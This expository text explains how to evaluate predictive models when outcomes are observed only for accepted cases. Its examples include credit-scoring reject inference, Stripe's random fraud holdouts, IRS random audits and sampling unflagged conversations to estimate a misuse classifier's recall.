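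The problem is worse when the old filter followed its own rule closely. Banasik and Crook point out that if the analyst can reproduce the bank's rule exactly, e₁ is zero for every applicant and so cannot correlate with default. They call it a paradox that perfect knowledge of the old rule makes both this method and weighting unusable. In their data, the estimated ρ was never significantly different from zero, and the bivariate probit's AUC on all applicants was 0.784 with or without the selection equation. Combining this method with weighting produced an estimated ρ of −0.99 for the top fifth and an AUC of 0.750.

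The Heckman model performed very badly when the simulated lender always followed its scorecard. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between acceptance and repayment that an accurate scorecard creates. The model beat their own training method only when overrides affected more than a fifth of decisions. On the micro-loans, a bivariate probit had a holdout AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.798 for the model that ignored rejects, though the probit could handle only 65 of the inputs. Adding the Mills ratio as an input to XGB raised the AUC to 0.803 but barely changed the bad rate. All these experiments tested training, but if a model predicts rejects' defaults poorly, its predictions are also poor substitutes for the missing outcomes when evaluating another model.

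More recent work, including *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), instead uses a shadow variable, which is related to the outcome but unrelated to acceptance once the inputs and the outcome are known. An example might be a supplier's warning flag that the officers never saw. Suppose that, in the medium band, 60% of accepted defaulters and 20% of accepted repayers have the flag. If 40% of the 150 rejects have it, their default rate d solves 0.6d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.4, so d is 50%, which is correct. This estimate accounts for the officers' private information even though the analyst doesn't know what it was.

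The method needs a flag whose frequency differs widely between defaulters and repayers. With 150 rejects, the share with the flag has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which gives the estimate of d a standard error of about 10 points. If the flag appeared in 25% of defaulters and 20% of repayers, the standard error of d would be nearly 70 points, making the estimate useless. The method also can't be used for the high band, because the bank accepted no one there and so can't learn how common the flag is among that band's defaulters and repayers.

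### Bayesian evaluation

Kozodoi and colleagues designed their evaluation method to work with any metric. It has five steps:

1. Combine accepts and rejects from the same period, in the proportions in which they applied.
2. Give each reject a prior probability of default, such as its score from the old scorecard.
3. Draw an outcome for each reject at random, using that probability.
4. Calculate the metric on the accepts' real outcomes and the rejects' drawn ones.
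5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average result stops changing.

If the old scorecard gave everyone in the high band a 62% risk, a typical draw would contain 187 defaulters among the 300. The average default rate would be 32% and the average AUC about 0.77, as with the logistic regression above. The method is therefore a form of outcome modelling that uses random draws instead of algebra. It is Bayesian only in a loose sense, because the data never update the prior. The spread of results across draws doesn't show whether the prior is right.

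The researchers compared this method with others on the Monedo loans, using performance on the random holdout as the true value. The figures are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Evaluation method | AUC | Partial AUC | Brier score | Bad rate among accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Weighting | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | – | – | 0.051 | 0.117 |
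| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

The remaining AUC error of 0.011 is about the smallest this test could detect, because the holdout AUC has a standard error of about 0.01.

The comparison may have been unfair to the two competing methods. The appendix mostly describes the weights as the number of accepts in a cluster of similar applicants divided by the number of holdout or validation cases there. Proper weights are the inverse of this ratio. If the code matches the description, it gave the most weight to the kinds of applicants who were already overrepresented. The doubly robust version multiplied the accepts' actual losses and the rejects' predicted losses by these weights and averaged the result. This differs from the formula given earlier and lacks its guarantee. An analyst could also, in principle, fill the blanks in the doubly robust row, because the AUC is an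 average over pairs and the same correction can be applied to pairs.

In the simulated acceptance loop, Bayesian evaluation more than halved the error in both the bad rate and the AUC, with the AUC error falling from 0.221 to 0.100. The prior came from the model under test, trained only on accepted cases and then recalibrated. The bad-rate estimates were almost correct on average but still far off in individual runs, while most of the remaining AUC error was systematic. With a perfect prior, the estimated bad rate was accurate at every acceptance rate, so the remaining error comes mainly from the prior.

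### What better evaluation is worth

An evaluation error costs a lender money only if it changes a decision. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore simulated a lender choosing to approve between 10% and 50% of applicants, using each evaluation method in turn to predict the bad rate at each share. They combined the bad rates from the Spanish data with US loan terms, which averaged $375 at 17.33% interest.

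Bayesian evaluation raised the expected return by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent. The gain was largest when the lender lost 40% to 80% of what a defaulter owed. Every method recommended approving as many people as possible when the lender lost less than 30%, and as few as possible when it lost nearly everything.

For losses of 50%, the paper reports the gain as $29.27 per loan, compared with $2.97 from its improved training method. The $29.27 figure is not quite consistent with the paper's stated maximum of 5.67 cents per dollar, because on a $375 loan it amounts to 7.8 cents per dollar. The paper's headline profit improvement of about 8% appears to be the same 7.8 cents, which is a return on the amount lent rather than a percentage increase in profit. The ranking of the two gains is more believable than their dollar amounts, because the errors in evaluation on these loans were also larger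 than the gains from better training.

### Whether the old model can vindicate itself

Using the old model's scores as the prior risks making the evaluation circular. In the loan example, suppose an analyst runs Bayesian evaluation with this prior when the old model is the decision tree, which predicts a 30% default rate in the high band, and the challenger correctly predicts 70%.

| Model | Brier score with the old model's prior | True Brier score |
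|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.162 | 0.210 |
| Challenger | 0.210 | 0.162 |

The evaluation reverses the true result because of how the Brier score is calculated. If the old model supplies a prior of p for a reject and another model predicts f, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The second term is zero only when f = p, so any challenger that disagrees with the old model about rejects has a higher expected error on them, whether or not it is right.

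Kozodoi and colleagues tested Bayesian evaluation with bad priors, which they made by flipping labels at random or shifting all the probabilities up or down. It still beat ignoring the rejects. But training on accepts produces a different kind of error, in which the model is confidently wrong about one type of applicant.

The method probably did well at Monedo because models trained on its accepted applicants happened to rank unfiltered applicants well, with an AUC of about 0.80. Another lender can't check whether its own model does this without the holdout that the method is supposed to replace. Monedo also had an unusually large number of inputs, in the thousands, and Bayesian evaluation helped less with fewer.

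A rough prior is therefore likely to be better than ignoring the rejects when estimating how one model will perform. When choosing between an incumbent and a challenger, the analyst should run the evaluation at least twice, once with each model's scores as the prior. If the winner changes, the choice of prior is determining the result.

### Counting who loses a place

In their 2019 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids guessing rejects' outcomes. They designed it for checking whether adding rejects to the training data has improved a model. The analyst first trains a model on accepts and notes which held-out accepts it would approve. After retraining with some rejects included, the analyst adds other rejects to the held-out group and approves the same share again. Some of the original choices now lose their places to rejects, and the lender knows how those people's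 loans turned out. The measure, called kickout, is

[K_B / p − K_G / (1 − p)] / (S_B / p),

where K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good borrowers who lost their places, S_B is the number of bad borrowers in the original selection, and p is their share of it.

For example, suppose the first model approves 100 people, 20 of whom are bad borrowers. If retraining removes 10 bad and 8 good borrowers, kickout is (50 − 10) / 100 = 0.4. Removing people at random gives 0 on average, and removing all the bad borrowers and no good ones gives 1. This assumes that all bad loans are equally costly, all good loans are equally valuable, and rejects are riskier than accepts on average.

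Kickout, the measure mentioned earlier, ranked 28 models in an order that had a correlation of 0.41 with their order on the random holdout, which is promising but weak evidence. It also ignores who takes the vacated places. If retraining made a model rank the high band as the safest, the bank could replace its entire selection with people who default 70% of the time. Everyone originally selected, good and bad borrowers alike, would lose their place, and kickout would be 0, the same as for a harmless random change. Kickout can help choose among similar models, but it doesn't estimate any model's AUC or bad rate.

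### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still report the range of values consistent with the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which considers every possible value of the missing outcomes. In the loan example, 130 accepted applicants default. If none of the 300 rejected applicants would default, the full-population rate is 13%, and if all of them would, it is 43%. By the same method, the three-band model's AUC is between 0.43 and 0.90.

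Limits this wide are rarely enough to base a decision on, but the analyst can add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows the limits. If the high band is at least as risky as the medium band, the default rate is between 22% and 43% and the AUC is between 0.64 and 0.90. If the odds of default in the high band are also within a factor of two of the logistic regression's estimate of 1.65 to 1, the default rate is between 27% and 36%.

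Knowing the overall default rate from an outside source can help even more. If a credit bureau told the bank that 34% of such applicants default, the high band's rate would have to be 70%. Banasik and Crook found that this kind of knowledge can improve classification. With only the top fifth accepted, their model classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on everyone. Setting the first model's cutoff to match the true share of good applicants raised its accuracy to 72.6%, about two-thirds of the possible gain.

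Sensitivity analysis puts a limit on hidden information instead of assuming there is none. Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy developed a version for predictive models, in which the analyst states how much the risk of rejects may differ from that of accepts with the same inputs.

In the officers' example, medium-risk accepts default at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If an analyst assumes that the odds among medium-risk rejects are one to three times as high, the rejects' default rate is at most 25%, and the rate for the whole band is between 10% and 17.5%. Stating the limit lets readers see the assumption, but the assumption can still be wrong. Here the warning sign multiplied the odds by nine, so the band's true rate is 30%, which is outside the range.

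It is often more useful to ask how strong the hidden information would have to be to change the decision. If the bank loses money once more than 20% of the band defaults, approving the whole band becomes a mistake when the rejects' odds of default exceed about 3.9 times the accepts'. The court judgment in the earlier example multiplied the odds by six, so hidden information of that strength could change this bank's decision.

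Comparing two models can require less information than measuring either one, because rejects for whom both models make the same prediction don't affect the difference in their Brier scores. The old model and the challenger in the circularity example disagree only about the high band, where the old model predicts 30% and the challenger 70%. The challenger's squared error is 0.4 lower for each defaulter in that band and 0.4 higher for each repayer, so the challenger is better if more than half the band would default. Under the factor-of-two assumption above, the band's default rate is between 45% and 77%, so the bank can't tell which model is better until it observes some outcomes there.

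## Keeping a random sample in a deployed system

The bank in the last example could get the outcomes it lacks by lending to a few high-band applicants chosen at random. Payment companies, tax authorities and lenders have done something similar in deployed systems, accepting the fraud, audits of honest people or bad loans that result.

### Letting through some payments that look fraudulent

Stripe processes online payments for other businesses and blocks payments that its model rates as too risky. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Stripe manager Manapat described how the company retrained the model after a year of blocking. The new model used the same inputs, algorithm and amount of data as the first, but it did much worse in validation and then in use. Manapat agreed that fraudsters adapt but attributed most of the decline to the first model's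 blocking, which had changed the data.

Stripe addressed this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waiting to see whether cardholders disputed them. Manapat explains the arithmetic with invented numbers. In the example, the model blocks payments that score above 50, except for a random 5%.

| Score | Payments | Allowed | Fraud among allowed | Weight | Estimated fraud |
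|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or below | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Each allowed payment with a high score counts 20 times because it represents itself and 19 others that stayed blocked. With these weights, the model flags an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%, and 80% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. Without the weights, an analyst would count 4,000 of 14,000 frauds and report a recall of 29%.

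This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the company set the probabilities itself, so it doesn't need to estimate them. Hidden information can't bias the result either, because the company used a random number to decide which risky payments to let through.

If the system lets through a uniform 5% of the payments it would otherwise block, many of them will almost certainly be fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the probability of letting a payment through as its score rises, for example from 30% at a score of 55 to 20% at 65 and perhaps one in 10,000 at 100. For each payment, the system logs the score, the probability, what the model would have done and what the system did.

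With this log, an analyst can test cutoffs and models that the company has never used. An ordinary A/B test, which splits live traffic between two models, compares only those two. In an example with four allowed payments, Manapat shows that raising the cutoff from 50 to 62 would increase precision from 56% to 100% and leave recall at 83%.

When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, large weights made the figures jump around. If the system allows one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each allowed payment carries a weight of 10,000 and can move the whole estimate when it enters or leaves the window. Repeated attempts were also a problem. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts aren't independent, so Manapat advises allowing or blocking the whole session together. A lender whose rejected applicants reapply would similarly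 need to randomize by person.

Manapat imagines a risk team that tolerates $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month, but doesn't disclose Stripe's real budget or sampling rates.

### How much precision the weights cost

In the three-band example, the bank could keep accepting the low and medium bands and also lend to a random 5% of the high band, which is 15 people. About 10 or 11 of them would default. Counting each of these 15 people 20 times gives a default rate of 33% or 35% for all 1,000 applicants. The true rate is 34%, and the low and medium bands alone gave 18.6%.

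The new estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. So 15 loans replace a systematic error of 15 points with a smaller random error that shrinks as the sample grows.

The loss of precision from unequal weights w is roughly

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

For 700 accepted applicants with a weight of 1 and 15 high-band borrowers with a weight of 20, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (700 + 15 × 400), or about 149. The bank has 715 outcomes, but its estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 149 applicants.

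A bank with 100,000 applicants in the same proportions would make 1,500 such loans at the same 5% rate, with a standard error of only 0.35 points. Precision depends mainly on the number of sampled rejects, so a large bank can sample a much smaller percentage of them.

### Random tax audits

Most audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, target returns that look wrong. A separate National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, and the IRS uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to update its formulas for choosing targets. Auditors go through these randomly chosen returns almost line by line, whereas in targeted audits they focus on specific issues.

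The random audits help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The gap averaged $496 billion a year in 2014–2016, or 15% of the tax owed, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024).

The outcomes recorded for a random sample can still be wrong. Auditors miss some unreported income even when they examine the whole return, so the IRS adjusts its estimates statistically for what they overlook. This adjustment raises the estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion, which means almost half of the higher figure depends on a model of auditors' mistakes.

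The random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes fees for professional help, hours spent gathering documents and the stress of an audit. The law offers no compensation. After similar complaints at a congressional hearing in 1995, the IRS came under pressure and stopped an earlier version of the program. The IRS could then no longer update its formulas for selecting returns to audit. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks this probably led to more audits of honest taxpayers and less revenue.

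GAO reports that the sample has shrunk since the program resumed, from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. According to GAO, the IRS blames declining resources for the cuts since 2016. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but now includes fewer than 500 a year. A fivefold cut makes the margin of error about 2.2 times as wide.

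The IRS has also changed how it chooses the 4,000 returns. Machine-learning models first sort returns by their predicted risk and by how much an audit might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance. The IRS then draws 1,500 returns at random from the resulting groups, giving every return some chance of selection. It picks the other 2,500 because they are likely to produce large tax changes, so they can't represent the returns that the models rate as low-risk.

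### Combining targeted and random audits

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure noncompliance. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population of taxpayers, so they knew what an audit of each return would find. A simulated agency chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data.

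| How the agency chose and estimated | Tax found | Bias of estimate | Standard deviation of estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts, model-based estimate | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same with some random audits, model-based estimate | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same with some random audits, estimate from those alone | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
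| Adaptive Bin Sampling, weighted estimate | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average adjustment. Choosing only the most promising returns found over three times as much money as random selection, but its estimate of the average adjustment was off by 16.4%. Random selection also led to about 100 more audits a year that found little or nothing.

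Adaptive Bin Sampling, which Henderson and colleagues developed, groups returns by predicted adjustment. It picks a group at random, with riskier groups more likely to be picked, then picks a return at random from that group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, weighting gives an unbiased estimate. The method found almost as much money as pure targeting, but its estimate varied about twice as much from run to run as that from a fully random sample.

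The third row has the smallest total error, typically about 10% when its bias and standard deviation are combined, compared with 15% for random selection and 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. Its model can use data from earlier years, while the weighted estimates rely on the current year's audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes. A real agency could not measure the model's bias without a good random sample for comparison.

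### What a random sample of loans costs

Monedo's random holdout of 1,967 micro-loans, 66% of which went bad, revealed the errors described earlier. The following rough calculation uses illustrative loan terms, not Monedo's own, to estimate what a holdout of that size might cost.

Suppose each borrower receives $375 at 17.33% interest. A good borrower repays $440, and the lender earns $65. If the lender recovers half of the $440 from a bad borrower, it gets back $220 and loses $155. The average result per loan is

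0.34 × $65 − 0.66 × $155 ≈ −$80,

or about −$158,000 for all 1,967 loans. Funding and staff costs would add to this. For that money, the lender learns the full population's bad rate with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

The bad rate among the safest-ranked 30% is harder to estimate because only 590 of the sampled loans are in that group. At a rate of 20.6%, its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. Halving either error would take four times as many loans and cost about $630,000. A sample a quarter of the size would cost about $39,000 and double both errors.

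These terms are probably too harsh for a micro-lender. A lender would break even on them if about 30% of its loans went bad, but 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way did. A real lender with that record would have to charge more or recover more, which would also make the holdout cheaper. Some people in the holdout would have received loans anyway, so only the others add to the cost.

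Whether the price is reasonable depends on how many loans the lender will make using the results. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent from better evaluation, or about $21 on a $375 loan. If the holdout brought that full gain, it would pay for itself after about 7,400 loans. A lender that makes a few hundred loans a year would need another method.

### Choosing which rejects to accept

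In *Selection Bias Reduction in Credit Scoring Models*, Ditrich (2015) tested cheaper ways to sample rejected applicants. The data came from a large Czech bank that had offered credit cards to randomly chosen clients in 2012 and turned down only about the riskiest 5%. Of the 3,858 clients who got a card, 8.2% went bad. Ditrich set aside a third of the 3,858 for testing and pretended that the bank had rejected the lower-scoring half of the rest.

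A model trained on the remaining accepts had an AUC of 0.695 on the test group, which contained both halves. Ditrich then added a fifth of the simulated rejects to the training data in three ways. The first chose them uniformly at random. The second chose fewer people as the predicted default probability rose, and the third chose fewer as the expected loss rose. Both excluded the worst fifth of rejects on the measure they used.

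| Rejects added to training | AUC | Brier score | Expected loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Uniform random | 0.753 | 0.071 | 100 | 100 |
| Fewer with high default probability | 0.739 | 0.072 | 77 | 108 |
| Fewer with high expected loss | 0.747 | 0.071 | 56 | 77 |

The last two columns set the uniform sample at 100. Sampling by expected loss cut losses by 44%, but it was not the cheapest choice overall, because people who borrow little also pay little interest. It produced the lowest expected profit of the three. All three samples were profitable on average, so this bank would have gained by lending to these people even if it had learned nothing. (The profit figures assume that half of the cardholders pay interest.)

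The test group contained only about 100 bad borrowers, too few for the AUCs to rank the three sampling methods reliably. But sampling by expected loss clearly distorted the measured risk. In one group of rejects, 12% of people went bad, compared with 7% in the sample. Weighting by the known selection probabilities could correct most of this distortion, but not for the worst fifth, who had no chance of being selected. Measuring their risk requires giving them at least a small chance of acceptance.

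The best probabilities balance cost against uncertainty. For a given budget, the number sampled from each group should be proportional to

(group size) × √(r(1 − r)) / √(cost per loan),

where r is the group's expected default rate. Suppose a lender rejects 5,000 borderline applicants who would default 40% of the time and 5,000 high-risk applicants who would default 90% of the time. On the loan terms above, a borderline loan costs $23 on average and a high-risk loan costs $133.

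Accepting 5% of each group costs about $39,000 and gives an estimate of the default rate among rejects with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Accepting 9% of the borderline group and 2.3% of the high-risk group gives the same standard error for about $25,500. The accepted borrowers then have a weight of 11 each in the borderline group and 44 each in the high-risk group.

This plan works best for estimating the default rate or deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly. It is less suitable for evaluating a challenger that would approve people the incumbent rejects by a wide margin, because the sample contains few of them.

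### Running a new model silently

Many companies first run a new model in shadow mode, where it scores every live case but the old model still makes all the decisions. Engineers can check that the inputs arrive correctly and that the scores look sensible, and analysts can see how often the two models disagree.

However, a silent run produces no new outcomes for rejected applicants. Suppose that, among the 1,000 applicants, the challenger would approve 60 whom the incumbent rejects. The lender can identify these 60 but won't learn whether they would have repaid, however long the silent run lasts.

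The list of disagreements shows where a random sample would be most useful. A 5% sample of all rejects would include only about three of the 60. The lender could instead accept half of the 60 at random, which would give 30 outcomes, and accept a smaller share of the other rejects. An A/B test would also produce outcomes for some of the 60, because the challenger would approve those assigned to it, but it would produce no outcomes for people both models reject.

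### Harm, legal duties and old samples

In Monedo's holdout, about 1,300 people fell at least three months behind on a loan. The company would probably have refused many of them if it had scored their applications. A default can lead to debt collection and a damaged credit record, and the lender's cost calculation doesn't include these harms.

Reducing the harm can change the outcome the lender wants to measure. Smaller loans are easier to repay, so their default rate may understate the rate for loans of the normal size. Telling borrowers in advance that the lender will forgive unpaid debts would give them less reason to repay. Forgiving the debt after recording the default avoids both problems but costs more. For research audits, the Taxpayer Advocate Service similarly proposes compensating people whose tax doesn't change and considering waiving any tax and penalties the audits uncover,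 except in cases of fraud.

The law can limit random acceptance or encourage it. Many countries require lenders to check that borrowers can afford a loan, so a lender there can't simply ignore the result of that check. US agencies must estimate their improper payments. Henderson and colleagues cite 2018 federal guidance that called for statistically valid estimates with a margin of error of 3 percentage points or better. Estimating a yes-or-no share near 50% that precisely would take about 1,070 random cases.

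In some settings, random acceptance can't be justified, however small the sample. A court can't release a defendant who has threatened a witness just to observe the outcome, and a surgeon can't perform a risky operation on a patient who doesn't need it. Randomizing only borderline cases may be defensible when experts disagree about them, but the results then apply only to those cases.

A random sample also goes out of date. GAO's 2024 report still relied on tax gap estimates for 2014–2016 because research audits take years to finish and analyze. The IRS planned to publish its next report in summer 2026, but *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reported in September that the report was late. Fraud data arrive faster, but Stripe still waited about 60 days for disputes before using a payment in training or validation.

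Instead of making 1,967 random loans at once, a lender could make about 38 a week for a year. This would help it notice a gradual change, but the bad rate for any single week would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Pooling several months makes the estimate more precise but slower to reflect a recession or a new kind of applicant.

### Reviewing content that no one flagged

Online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies use them to find attempts to misuse their models. People review mostly what the classifiers flag. These reviews show how many flags are false alarms, but the harmful items the classifiers missed stay unlabeled. A company that treats all unflagged items as harmless will measure a recall of 100%.

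This problem is easier to fix than the lender's because the conversations have already taken place, and reviewers can read them without having to allow any further action. The main drawbacks are the time reviewers spend and the loss of privacy for users. But harmful conversations are usually rare, so a random sample may contain very few.

Suppose a classifier screens a million conversations with an AI model and flags 1,000. Reviewers confirm that 600 of these are misuse. They also read 5,000 random unflagged conversations and find two more cases. Each of the 5,000 represents about 200 conversations, so the classifier missed an estimated 400 cases, for an estimated recall of 60%. Because the reviewers found only two cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 50 to 1,440, which corresponds to a recall between 29% and 93%.

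Even if the sample contained no cases, the classifier could still be missing some. When a random sample of n items contains none of the cases sought, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. Here, that limit would allow for up to 600 missed cases and a recall as low as 50%.

Reviewing more of the conversations that scored just below the cutoff can make the estimate of missed cases more precise. Suppose 300 of the 400 missed cases are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. If reviewers spend 1,000 of their 5,000 reviews there and the rest on the other 979,000 conversations, the standard error of the estimated number missed falls from about 280 to about 175. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring conversations. Ignoring them would make the estimate look more precise, but it would leave out the 100 cases the classifier was most wrong about.

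Reviewers' mistakes matter more when misuse is rare. If a sample of 5,000 conversations contains two real cases of misuse, and reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as misuse, they will produce about five false cases. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent case. Hiding the classifier's score from reviewers also helps, because they may read a conversation less carefully if they know it scored low.

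An AI reviewer could read far more conversations than people can, but it may overlook the same things as the classifier, so people would still need to check a random sample of the conversations that both systems passed. Checking conversations one at a time may also miss someone who spreads a harmful project over 20 innocent-looking conversations, so measuring that kind of misuse requires a random sample of accounts.
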